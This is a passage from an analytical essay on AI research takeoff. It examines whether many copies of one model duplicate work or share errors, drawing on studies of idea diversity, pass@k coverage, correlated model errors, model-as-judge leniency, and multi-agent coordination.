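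The First World War provides some evidence of what researchers do when they can't read each other's work, because scientists on opposite sides lost most of their contact. mattsclancy describes a study of the titles of their papers, which became less alike each year until the war ended. If isolated groups had kept making the same discoveries, their titles should have stayed similar. Communication prevents duplication, but it also gives people the same starting points, so without it their interests can diverge. SLA's Workers couldn't see each other's work either, and without assignments three of them wrote the same feature. However, they had started from the same code and had little time to diverge.

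### People and models on the same task

No published study appears to have given the same research problem to equal numbers of people and AI copies and counted the distinct results from each group. Some studies do compare the ideas that people and models produce from the same starting point.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started with 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of these earlier papers and asked for a new research idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified all the human and AI ideas by motivation, such as explaining a contradiction or removing a bottleneck, and by method, with seven categories for each.

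The models strongly favoured one kind of motivation, connecting separate lines of work, which accounted for between 47 and 64 per cent of their ideas, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. Chen and colleagues measured the overall variety of motivations with entropy, which is highest when all the categories are equally common. By this measure, the human motivations were as varied as six equally common kinds would be, while the models' were as varied as three to four and a half.

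A narrower range of ideas should lead to more duplication, but the study doesn't measure duplication itself, and two projects can both connect separate lines of work and have nothing else in common. The comparison was also harder for the models, since the human ideas came from thousands of research teams who could draw on their own experiments and conversations. But that is roughly the comparison that matters for takeoff, where copies of one model would replace a varied population of people.

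Brainstorming studies compare copies with people more directly, because they collect many answers to the same question. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reanalyses five datasets from four such studies. In one study, 42 Dutch students thought of 774 alternative uses for objects, and GPT-3 produced 781. The AI's ideas were more alike than the human ones in all five datasets, with a pooled difference in similarity of 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). The models in these studies are old, and thinking of uses for objects requires no experiments. The measure is also an average similarity, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow with the number of ideas.

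Some evidence suggests that it would. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study by Moon and colleagues in which each additional AI essay contributed fewer new ideas to a collection than each additional human essay, and the gap in diversity widened as the collection grew. A lower λ for AI would produce this pattern, but an equal λ with a lower starting point would too. If a collection of human essays always contained twice as many different ideas as an AI collection of the same size, the difference between the totals would still widen, even though doubling either collection would increase its ideas by the same proportion. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether the ratio between the totals changes as the collections grow.

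## Evidence on whether copies share the same errors

Copies that repeat each other's work waste compute but still produce a result, but if they all fail at the same things, running more of them achieves nothing. Researchers can test for shared failures by giving one model the same problem many times. Each attempt uses the same weights but different random draws, so $k$ attempts are equivalent to $k$ copies working separately.

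### What more attempts find

Coverage, also called pass@k, is the share of a set of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at problem $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, the expected coverage is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$, the expression from the search model, over all the problems. Coverage rises with $k$ as long as some unsolved problem has a $p_i$ above zero.

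In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of problems a model solves at least once rises with the number of attempts. With one attempt per problem, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults. With 250 attempts it fixed 56 per cent, while the best system of the time fixed 43 per cent in one attempt. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 per cent of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000.

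If output is the number of problems solved, these gains correspond to an average λ of 0.23 for the DeepSeek model and 0.64 for Gemma. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because the model started at 15.9 per cent and so couldn't improve more than about sixfold. The experiment also gave every problem the same number of attempts, whereas a laboratory would move its copies to other problems once one succeeded.

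Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Model size doesn't explain the failure, because Gemma-2B solved some of the problems and is about a sixth the size of the largest Pythia model. In practice, the Pythia models shared a blind spot that more copies didn't remove, though different training might have.

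### Whether training narrows what copies can reach

All these models are old and weak by current standards, and the way developers now train models to reason may change these results. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to right answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after this training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The trained models did better with one attempt, but the "base" models, which had not had this training, did better when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

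In one training run, the model's success rate on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while its coverage at 256 attempts (the share of problems it solved at least once) kept falling. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training helps a model find solutions it could already reach but makes it lose others. They recovered only a little of the lost coverage when they raised the temperature until the trained model's output was as random as the base model's.

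One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also right. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on the science and mathematics questions. A language model judged the reasoning, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest verdicts by hand.

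Lucky guesses don't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They saw the same reversal in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests, so guessing rarely works. They also read the base model's answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of them.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation that reconciles much of this. Training typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is already almost certain:

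$$1-\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

Further training on that problem can't improve coverage, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Chen and colleagues found that during training the model became able to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then changed the method to give the most weight to problems with no successes yet, less to those with a few, and none to those the model solved in at least half of its attempts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

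| Problems | Attempts | Base model | Standard training | Changed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The changed method lost a little accuracy on single attempts but kept or improved coverage. On AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems, standard training lost a net two and the changed method gained three. The models tested were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

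Other work supports the idea that the narrowing depends on how developers train the model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the problems most at risk from the narrowing were those the base model rarely solved, and proposed not changing the model's behaviour on them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) had a teacher guide the model on problems near or beyond its limit, which raised both single-attempt accuracy and coverage at 256 attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

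Standard training improved a single copy but made large numbers of copies less useful. This matters for takeoff models because a developer who judged its AI researchers only by how well one of them performed might lower λ without noticing.

### Sixty-eight open problems

AI researchers would mostly work on questions without known answers, unlike those in school competitions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All were open in August 2026, and Bloom chose them for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each model had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

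A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often spending more money, and its total rose to five. For one of the three additional problems, which Erdős posed in 1931, Astra found a counterexample to his conjecture about how tightly whole numbers can be packed if every selection from them must have a different sum. The table covers all attempts, including the original run.

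| Conjecture | Attempts | Solved | Different arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| No. 126 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No. 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| No. 548 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No. 571 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 56 others | 172 in total | 0 | – |

Copies of Astra appear to succeed and fail on the same conjectures. They solved two conjectures every time, never solved 56, and had mixed results on only three. However, the copies varied in how they solved them. On a first, admittedly superficial, reading, Adamczewski and Bloom counted seven different arguments among the 12 solutions to the three conjectures that Astra solved more than once, including the two it always solved.

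But the results are weak evidence of what a thousand copies could do, because nobody tried a conjecture more than six times. If every attempt at the other 56 conjectures had the same chance of success, 172 failures in a row would make a chance above about 1.7 per cent unlikely. The failures are compatible with a 1 per cent chance per attempt, which would make a thousand copies almost certain to solve each conjecture, and also with a one-in-a-million chance, which would give them a 0.1 per cent chance on each.

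The extra attempts also varied in budget and system setup, so some of the additional solutions may be due more to larger budgets than to the number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run, and suggests systematically testing how solutions grow with budget and with the number of attempts. Lean is another complication, because a copy could find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it.

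At least some of the unsolved conjectures were solvable by AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra had therefore failed at least once on a dozen conjectures that people or AI systems solved within about two months. We don't know how many attempts those solutions took, so we can't tell whether they needed a better model or just more copies.

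### How often copies err together

Coverage figures contain a measurement of shared failure that is easy to miss. Let $P_1$ be the coverage with one attempt and $P_2$ the coverage with two. The chance that two attempts at the same problem both succeed is $2P_1 - P_2$, so the correlation between their successes is

$$\rho = \frac{2P_1 - P_2 - P_1^2}{P_1(1-P_1)}$$

On MATH-500, the base model tested by Chen and colleagues solved 64.5 per cent of problems with one attempt and 76.2 per cent with two. Two attempts at the same problem therefore both succeeded 52.8 per cent of the time. Independent attempts with the same accuracy would both succeed 41.6 per cent of the time, so the correlation between attempts was 0.49. It was 0.76 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.67 after the changed method. On AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.42 for the base model, 0.55 after standard reinforcement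 learning and 0.42 after the changed method.

These correlations are high. At 0.76, the formula for the effective number of judges would make any number of copies worth no more than 1.3 independent ones. But much of the correlation must come from the problems themselves, because some are hard for everybody, and even unrelated solvers tend to fail the same ones. Isolating the effect of shared weights would require the same calculation for a varied group of people, or at least for different models, on the same problems.

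Copies also tend to agree on the same wrong answers, as the vote counts in Brown and colleagues' experiments show. They had a small Llama model attempt a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote, or with a separate model trained to score answers, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. On most of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but neither method selected it.

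For comparison, several groups have measured how often different models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where questions had more options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

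The two models in these data closest to being copies were Llama models, one of which appears to be the other with vision added. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others, and so did more accurate models, whoever made them.

Models can choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict because the writers of multiple-choice questions include wrong answers that look right, which also mislead people. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Such mistakes could explain some of the results in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. Shared errors still make it less useful to combine models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models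 Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best model alone, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

If different models agree this much, copies of one model presumably agree at least as much on the same questions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues that examined the outputs of a single model. The programs the model wrote varied less than those in its training data, and neither a higher temperature nor different prompts solved the problem.

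### When one copy checks another

A laboratory that runs thousands of copies will produce more results than people can read, so it will probably have AI check them. If the checker works out its own answer and approves any result that matches, it will approve every error that it also makes.

Suppose the checker also misses half of the questions the worker gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of the questions they both miss, the checker approves 30 per cent of the worker's errors. If they match on 97 per cent, as the two Llama models did, it approves about 49 per cent. A copy that always gave its most likely answer would match the worker every time and approve everything. Extra checkers help only if their mistakes differ. Three checkers that each let through 30 per cent of errors would together let through under 3 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated, but still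 30 per cent if their mistakes were identical.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they marked each model's answers against those of another model, the judge, instead of the official answers. Scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate models, because a right answer was marked wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong.

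Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that read free-text answers and decided whether each was correct. Nine judges marked 39 models on 8,707 questions, without seeing the official answers. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of each judge and model separately, from a multiple-choice version of the questions. Their measure is

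$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would. It is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for perfect agreement.

Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This was partly because the judges were capable models, and so were the models most like them. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, depending on the judge. In one case, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

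Goel and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models favour their own output. If leniency grows with similarity, a copy should be about the most lenient checker a developer could choose. However, the judges could use only their own knowledge. A copy that can run a program or look up a source may notice an error it would have made from memory.

Goel and colleagues also found that different models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Using another company's model as the checker may therefore help less in future.

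### Errors that experiments catch and errors they miss

Lean rejects an invalid proof even if every copy believes it. Carlini's copies of Claude could likewise use GCC to find which files their compiler had compiled incorrectly. AI research has many checks of this kind. If every copy wrongly expects a new method to make training more efficient, a training run can show them that it doesn't.

A shared error of this sort wastes an experiment, but it doesn't make extra copies useless. Suppose varied researchers find an improvement in one experiment out of five, and copies find one in only one out of ten because of shared misconceptions. With the same number of experiments, the copies would progress half as fast. The ratio would be the same for ten copies as for ten thousand, so λ would not change.

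The results of AI experiments can depend on the copies' own judgments, though. Developers often use language models to grade the answers of the model they are testing, so an error that both models make can end up in the result. Automatic grading can also miss bad reasoning. In one of Wen and colleagues' training runs, the model eventually got nearly all the easier training questions right, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. The grading program checked only the final answers, so it also rewarded correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

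Similarity is also a disadvantage when language models label training data for other models. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, the stronger models gained more on tasks where the two differed more. Copies that prepare training data for a similar successor may therefore improve it less than a different model would.

Errors in choosing what to test are harder to detect. If every copy dismisses a promising method, none of them runs the experiment that would have proved them wrong. The published tests provide almost no evidence about such errors, because the AIs did not choose the questions. Bloom chose the Erdős conjectures, and people wrote the competition problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their own test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part.

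A developer could measure these errors by having copies and a varied group of people rank the same research proposals, then running a random sample of the ones each group rejected. This would show how often copies reject ideas that work, and whether people would have chosen those ideas. The developer could afford this for small experiments, but testing a proposal that needs most of its chips for months would mean devoting a large training run to an idea that all its AI researchers had advised against.

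## Whether coordination and added variety can reduce the penalty

Takeoff models treat λ as a constant, but laboratories may be able to raise it. SLA's copies made faster progress when an Advisor gave each a separate experiment, and Carlini's copies of Claude became useful on the Linux kernel only after he found a way to split up the task. If AI researchers can invent such methods, the parallelization penalty may shrink as their numbers grow. It is unclear whether it would shrink fast enough, and whether better organisation can make up for copies having the same weights.

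### A limit that can rise

Trammell built a growth model around this possibility. His example is a project to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so a larger team could contribute. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", a term that covers anything that helps researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results, including Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents.

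In the model, useful research input is either the raw input $R$ or the amount $P$ that current parallelization technology can absorb, whichever is smaller:

$$\text{useful input} = \min(R, P)$$

Extra researchers speed up progress as they do in other models until the limit is reached, after which they add nothing and λ is effectively zero. Trammell finds it implausible that λ could stay constant at every population size.

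He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, but full automation could change that by making the supply grow much faster. He describes three possible outcomes. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the limit on parallelization never matters and the usual models are right. If it improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than ideas get harder to find, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

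Trammell's essay gives no numbers for these cases, but some can be calculated from Forethought's law of motion. With a fixed stock of chips and α at 0.5, each doubling of software raises research input by 41 per cent (a factor of $2^{0.5}$). To offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, useful input has to rise by a factor of $2^{\beta/\lambda}$, which is a 33 per cent increase at Forethought's median values.

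| Rise in the limit each time software doubles | Result once the limit matters |
|---|---|
| 41 per cent or more | Progress accelerates at least as strongly as in the usual model |
| Between 33 and 41 per cent | Progress accelerates more slowly |
| 33 per cent | Growth stays exponential |
| Less than 33 per cent | Growth slows down |

The range that gives a slower explosion is narrow because r is only 1.2 to begin with. With an r of 2, progress would still accelerate even if the limit rose by as little as 19 per cent per doubling.

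In AI research, the limit depends partly on how long experiments take and on how well researchers can divide up the work and learn from each other's results. Identical researchers find it harder to come up with separate plans but easier to share results. A new copy can start with the same weights and working memory as an experienced colleague and can read all the code and experiment logs, without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time jump in the limit when AI takes over from people. After that, the limit would have to keep rising, but raising it is itself research, which is subject to the same limit.

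He also expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, though today's copies are much less diverse. He argues that artificial neural networks are far more malleable than brains, so developers could make copies differ through fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and continual learning (training that continues while a model works). This forecast depends on developers choosing to spend resources on variety.

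### Larger teams in practice

Several groups have tried to raise the limit by building better software for teams of agents. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system in which copies of one model organise themselves to reproduce existing programs. After six hours on pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent passed 33.9 per cent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 per cent and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 per cent.

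More than a thousand identical agents can therefore work on one project without halting it, but the gains were small. The first 127 extra agents added 17 percentage points to the share of tests passed, and the next 896 added four. If every test represented the same amount of progress, λ would be about 0.08 between one agent and 128. That figure is probably too low, because agents tend to pass the easy tests first and no team can pass more than 100 per cent. The larger teams also reached the same scores sooner, which is closer to the meaning of faster progress in takeoff models.

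According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports that scores on 24-hour tasks rose with diminishing returns as teams grew from one agent to a hundred. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested self-organising teams on scientific problems and found that the largest team was never the best. On one task, involving the COVID-19 virus's spike protein, the two smallest teams did better than the standard team of nine. The paper suggests that the value of extra agents depends partly on how many distinct research directions are worth pursuing.

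Some of the obstacles do not depend on how similar the agents are. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a system with over a thousand agent sessions working on programs for graphics processors. Early on, every processor was reserved and about five requests were waiting for each one, yet the processors were busy only 13 per cent of the time. Each agent kept its reservation while it did preparatory work that did not need a graphics processor. Adding agents at that point would probably have made the queue longer. After the developers moved the preparatory work out of the reserved period and made several other changes, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidate programs per hour on the same processors. A researcher who measured λ before these changes might have mistaken the effect of bad scheduling for the effect of duplicated ideas.

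The biggest example of coordination relied on people. *Avalon-M1* reports that OpenAI used groups of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and that the group that produced the proof ran roughly ten thousand agents at once. Human researchers decided which version of the problem each group would attempt, moved agents between problems and passed insights from group to group. OpenAI didn't try using a single agent, so we can't tell how much the additional agents contributed. The human planners may also have supplied some of the variety that the agents lacked.

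Coordination may become less valuable as models improve. *Avalon-M1* says that the gain from coordination shrinks as the single agent gets stronger. This could be because a strong agent has less room to improve on a fixed test, in which case the benefit might return on harder research problems.

### Asking copies for different ideas

A manager who divides up the work still needs different ideas to assign. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether varied ideas lead to better results in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* They collected 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench by agents using six different models. MLE-bench is a set of 75 machine-learning competitions in which an AI agent wins a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

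Each agent began by proposing up to five ideas. Audran-Reiss and colleagues noted which kind of model architecture each idea would use, such as decision trees or a transformer, and measured variety by the entropy of the distribution:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of ideas that use architecture $j$. Entropy is 0 if every idea uses the same architecture and 2 if the ideas are spread equally over four.

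Agents with higher entropy won more medals. The three stronger models planned an average of 3.5 different architectures per competition, compared with 2.8 for the three weaker ones. This doesn't show that variety caused the success, since a stronger model may both know more architectures and write better code.

The software around a model also affected variety. When OpenAI's o3 ran in a system called AIDE, two kinds of architecture made up 70 per cent of the first ideas, whereas in another system, AIRA, it took four kinds to reach 68 per cent. The weights were identical, so o3 could produce more varied ideas than it did in AIDE.

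To test whether more varied ideas cause better results, the researchers ran AIRA with another model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions, ten times each. The normal version showed the model its earlier ideas, asked for something different each time, and requested a mixture of simple and complex solutions. The changed version asked for similar ideas instead. With that change, the share of competitions in which the first five ideas used at most two architectures rose from 40 to 70 per cent. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and by 8.4 with another.

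Two of the 22 competitions accounted for about half of that fall. Both involved converting written text into the words people would say aloud. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a model called T5, couldn't get it to work and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to fall back on. Variety protected the agents from getting stuck on something they couldn't build, but Audran-Reiss and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether it also led them to better ideas.

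A developer might also gain less than the experiment suggests. It compared agents asked for variety with agents asked for similarity, so it doesn't show how much asking for variety helps compared with giving neither instruction. All the ideas in each attempt also came from one agent's search, whereas a laboratory would need to keep thousands of copies from pursuing the same ideas. When the researchers removed the requests for variety and tried different temperatures instead, the medal rate stayed about the same.

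The wording of an instruction can affect how varied a model's product ideas are. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that ideas became more varied when the model took on different personas or had to meet different functional constraints. But an agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder produced much less variety than a setup in which a person chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution. Their diversity scores (one minus the average similarity between ideas) were 0.575 and 0.739, respectively.

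### Nine copies with different starting points

Anthropic has tried giving each copy a different research direction. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on the correct answers.

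Each copy in one team received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as to consider tools for examining a model's internal workings or to think about giving some training examples more weight. The other team received no directions. The copies in both teams could read each other's findings.

The team with directions reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, says the copies without directions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. It puts their score at almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, which is below 0.7. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into 11 families and found that these copies soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own answers. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference could be luck.

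This is a large effect for a simple change, and evidence that much of the sameness in today's teams is duplicated effort rather than a shared blind spot. The copies could work in the other directions once someone mentioned them, but the researchers had provided the list. When they instead asked Claude to generate a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, progress was much worse. The pool was heavily skewed towards a few directions, including self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

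Kitcher's planner only had to know that a method existed, but a copy of Claude acting as planner may leave a method off the list, or list it among a hundred versions of the one it favours. A person can write a vague direction for each of nine copies in a few minutes, but for 30 million, somebody would have to find a way to generate directions that doesn't reproduce the model's own preferences.

A second weakness of the ready-made ideas was that many sounded good but didn't work. Copies committed to such ideas wasted compute that they would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results. Vague directions left copies free to change their plans.

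### How much worse a different idea can be

Spreading copies out has a cost, because the directions they would have chosen by themselves may be better on average. Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how many copies there are. Suppose the value of each copy's idea follows a normal distribution, and that the values of ideas from copies working in the same direction have correlation ρ. Only the best idea counts. If the copies work in separate directions instead, their ideas become independent but are worse on average by $d$ standard deviations. Separate directions are better when

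$$d < e_n\left(1-\sqrt{1-\rho}\right)$$

where $e_n$ is the expected value of the best of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

With a correlation of 0.5 and ideas whose quality typically varies by 10 points, ten copies should accept a loss of up to 4.5 points in average quality, a hundred copies up to 7.3, and a thousand up to 9.5. Large populations can therefore benefit from trying directions that a small team would be right to ignore, though the acceptable loss grows slowly with the number of copies.

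The calculation assumes that the laboratory can recognise the best idea. If testing takes a lot of resources, a thousand varied proposals that are mostly poor may be harder to use than a hundred good ones. Real systems can also have too much variety. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes VirSci, a simulated community of AI scientists. Its best configuration had eight members, five rounds of discussion and a diversity setting of 50 per cent. VirSci scored 5.24 for novelty, compared with 4.94 for a single agent, a modest gain for that much discussion.

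### When sharing makes a group agree too early

Sharing results stops copies from repeating finished work, but it can also make them all abandon a good method after a few unlucky results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 and 2010 with simulations of scientists who choose between methods and learn from each other's experiments. Groups whose members all saw each other's results agreed sooner, but groups with fewer connections were more likely to end up with the better method. Other philosophers later ran simulations and found this advantage only in a limited range of cases, mostly where the evidence is hard to interpret because the methods are nearly equal or the experiments are small.

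The quality of the evidence affects how often copies wrongly drop a good method. Suppose a new training method is better than the old one but wins only 60 per cent of small experiments. If ten copies all read the first result and drop the method when it fails, they lose it 40 per cent of the time. If each copy finishes its own experiment before reading the others' results, and they drop the method only when it wins fewer than five of the ten, they lose it 17 per cent of the time. If the experiments are right 90 per cent of the time, the copies lose the method 10 per cent of the time when they act on the first result and almost never when they wait for all ten.

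Identical copies may be especially prone to this, since they have no du Toit to keep going after a disappointing result. But an AI developer can remedy this simply, without keeping secrets, by requiring a minimum number of tests before anyone gives up on a method. The extra tests use compute, and the developer still has to decide which methods deserve them.

Discussion can narrow the range of ideas before anybody runs an experiment. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) notes that the way AI agents interact can make them converge prematurely in open-ended work. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies groups that write research proposals and treats each proposal as the product of the group's whole discussion, not as an independent sample. The search model assumed independent draws, so it could overestimate how many different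 ideas copies produce if they talk to each other before proposing anything.

A compromise is to let copies work together in small teams that don't communicate with each other. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared ways of dividing 100 copies of a Qwen model, from 100 separate agents to a single team of 100. At a fixed budget, the best team size was between these extremes. Adding separate agents soon yielded fewer new results, and 20 of them achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain that about 100 achieved. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent raised the score by 0.64 per cent when agents worked separately and by 1.27 per cent when they worked in teams.

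The best arrangement kept some copies from reading what others were doing. This could be because full sharing made copies agree too early, but large teams also spend more effort on communication, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A laboratory that pools everything may be giving up some variety it could have had without extra effort.

Copies can also get stuck on their own past work. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel outperformed a single agent on three of four tasks, but their progress slowed as their sessions grew longer. On an optimisation problem from a programming contest, they beat the single agent by 21 per cent but improved by only 1.2 per cent over the second half of their budget. Letting them communicate didn't prevent the plateau. A team that periodically discarded its old sessions did better. On one task, it finished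 15 per cent ahead of the parallel agents, even though they were still improving. So some of the limit that seems to come from shared weights may come from working memory, which a developer can easily clear.

### Changing the weights

Assignments, isolation and fresh memories can all reduce duplicated effort, but removing shared blind spots probably requires different training.

A little extra training may not make copies different enough, since the two closely related Llama models in Kim and colleagues' data still shared nearly all their wrong answers. Fine-tuning copies for different specialities could likewise give them different skills but leave most of their errors in common. Training separate models from scratch would make their errors differ more, but it would divide the compute that could have produced one better model. The developer would also lose some of the efficiency of running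 many copies of the same weights together.

Continual learning would spread these costs over time. If each copy's weights changed as it worked, copies on different projects would come to differ, much as human specialists do. But the developer would be tempted to merge what they had learned into one improved model and copy that, since a lesson is of limited use when only one copy has learned it. Each merger would remove some of the differences between copies. Whether AI teams become more diverse than human ones, as Trammell expects, may therefore depend less on how easily the networks can change than on whether a developer gains more from variety or from giving every copy the best available weights.

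### An experiment on NanoGPT

Laboratories could measure how fast they can reduce the parallelization penalty. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. He suggests the task of making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. The experimenter would look for the population size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or add coordination overhead, then measure how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

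He warns that the design has to separate two kinds of diminishing returns. Extra agents may add little because they get in each other's way, which is λ, or because the population has already found the easy improvements and the rest are harder, which is β. Comparing how good the software is at the end of the period mixes the two. A cleaner comparison uses the time that each population takes to reach the same level. If $n$ agents work with a constant λ and β, Forethought's law of motion gives

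$$T_n = \frac{S_1^{\beta}-S_0^{\beta}}{a\beta\,n^{\lambda}}$$

for the time to improve the software from $S_0$ to $S_1$, with the other constants absorbed into $a$. Every population faces the same sequence of difficulty, so β cancels out when one divides one time by another:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(T_1/T_n)}{\ln n}$$

If one agent took 50 days to reach the target and a hundred agents took 5, λ would be 0.5. This calculation isolates λ only if the number of chips grows with the number of agents. With a fixed number of chips, agents would also wait for each other's experiments to finish, and the calculated exponent would be closer to λα.

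The same experiment could isolate the effect of sameness, although Trammell doesn't propose this. A second set of populations would mix different models, each about as good as the first when working alone. If the two sets had the same λ, copying one model would not add to the penalty at those sizes. If the mixed populations had a higher λ but the gap disappeared once a planner assigned research directions, the problem would be duplicated effort. If the gap remained, that would be evidence of shared blind spots.

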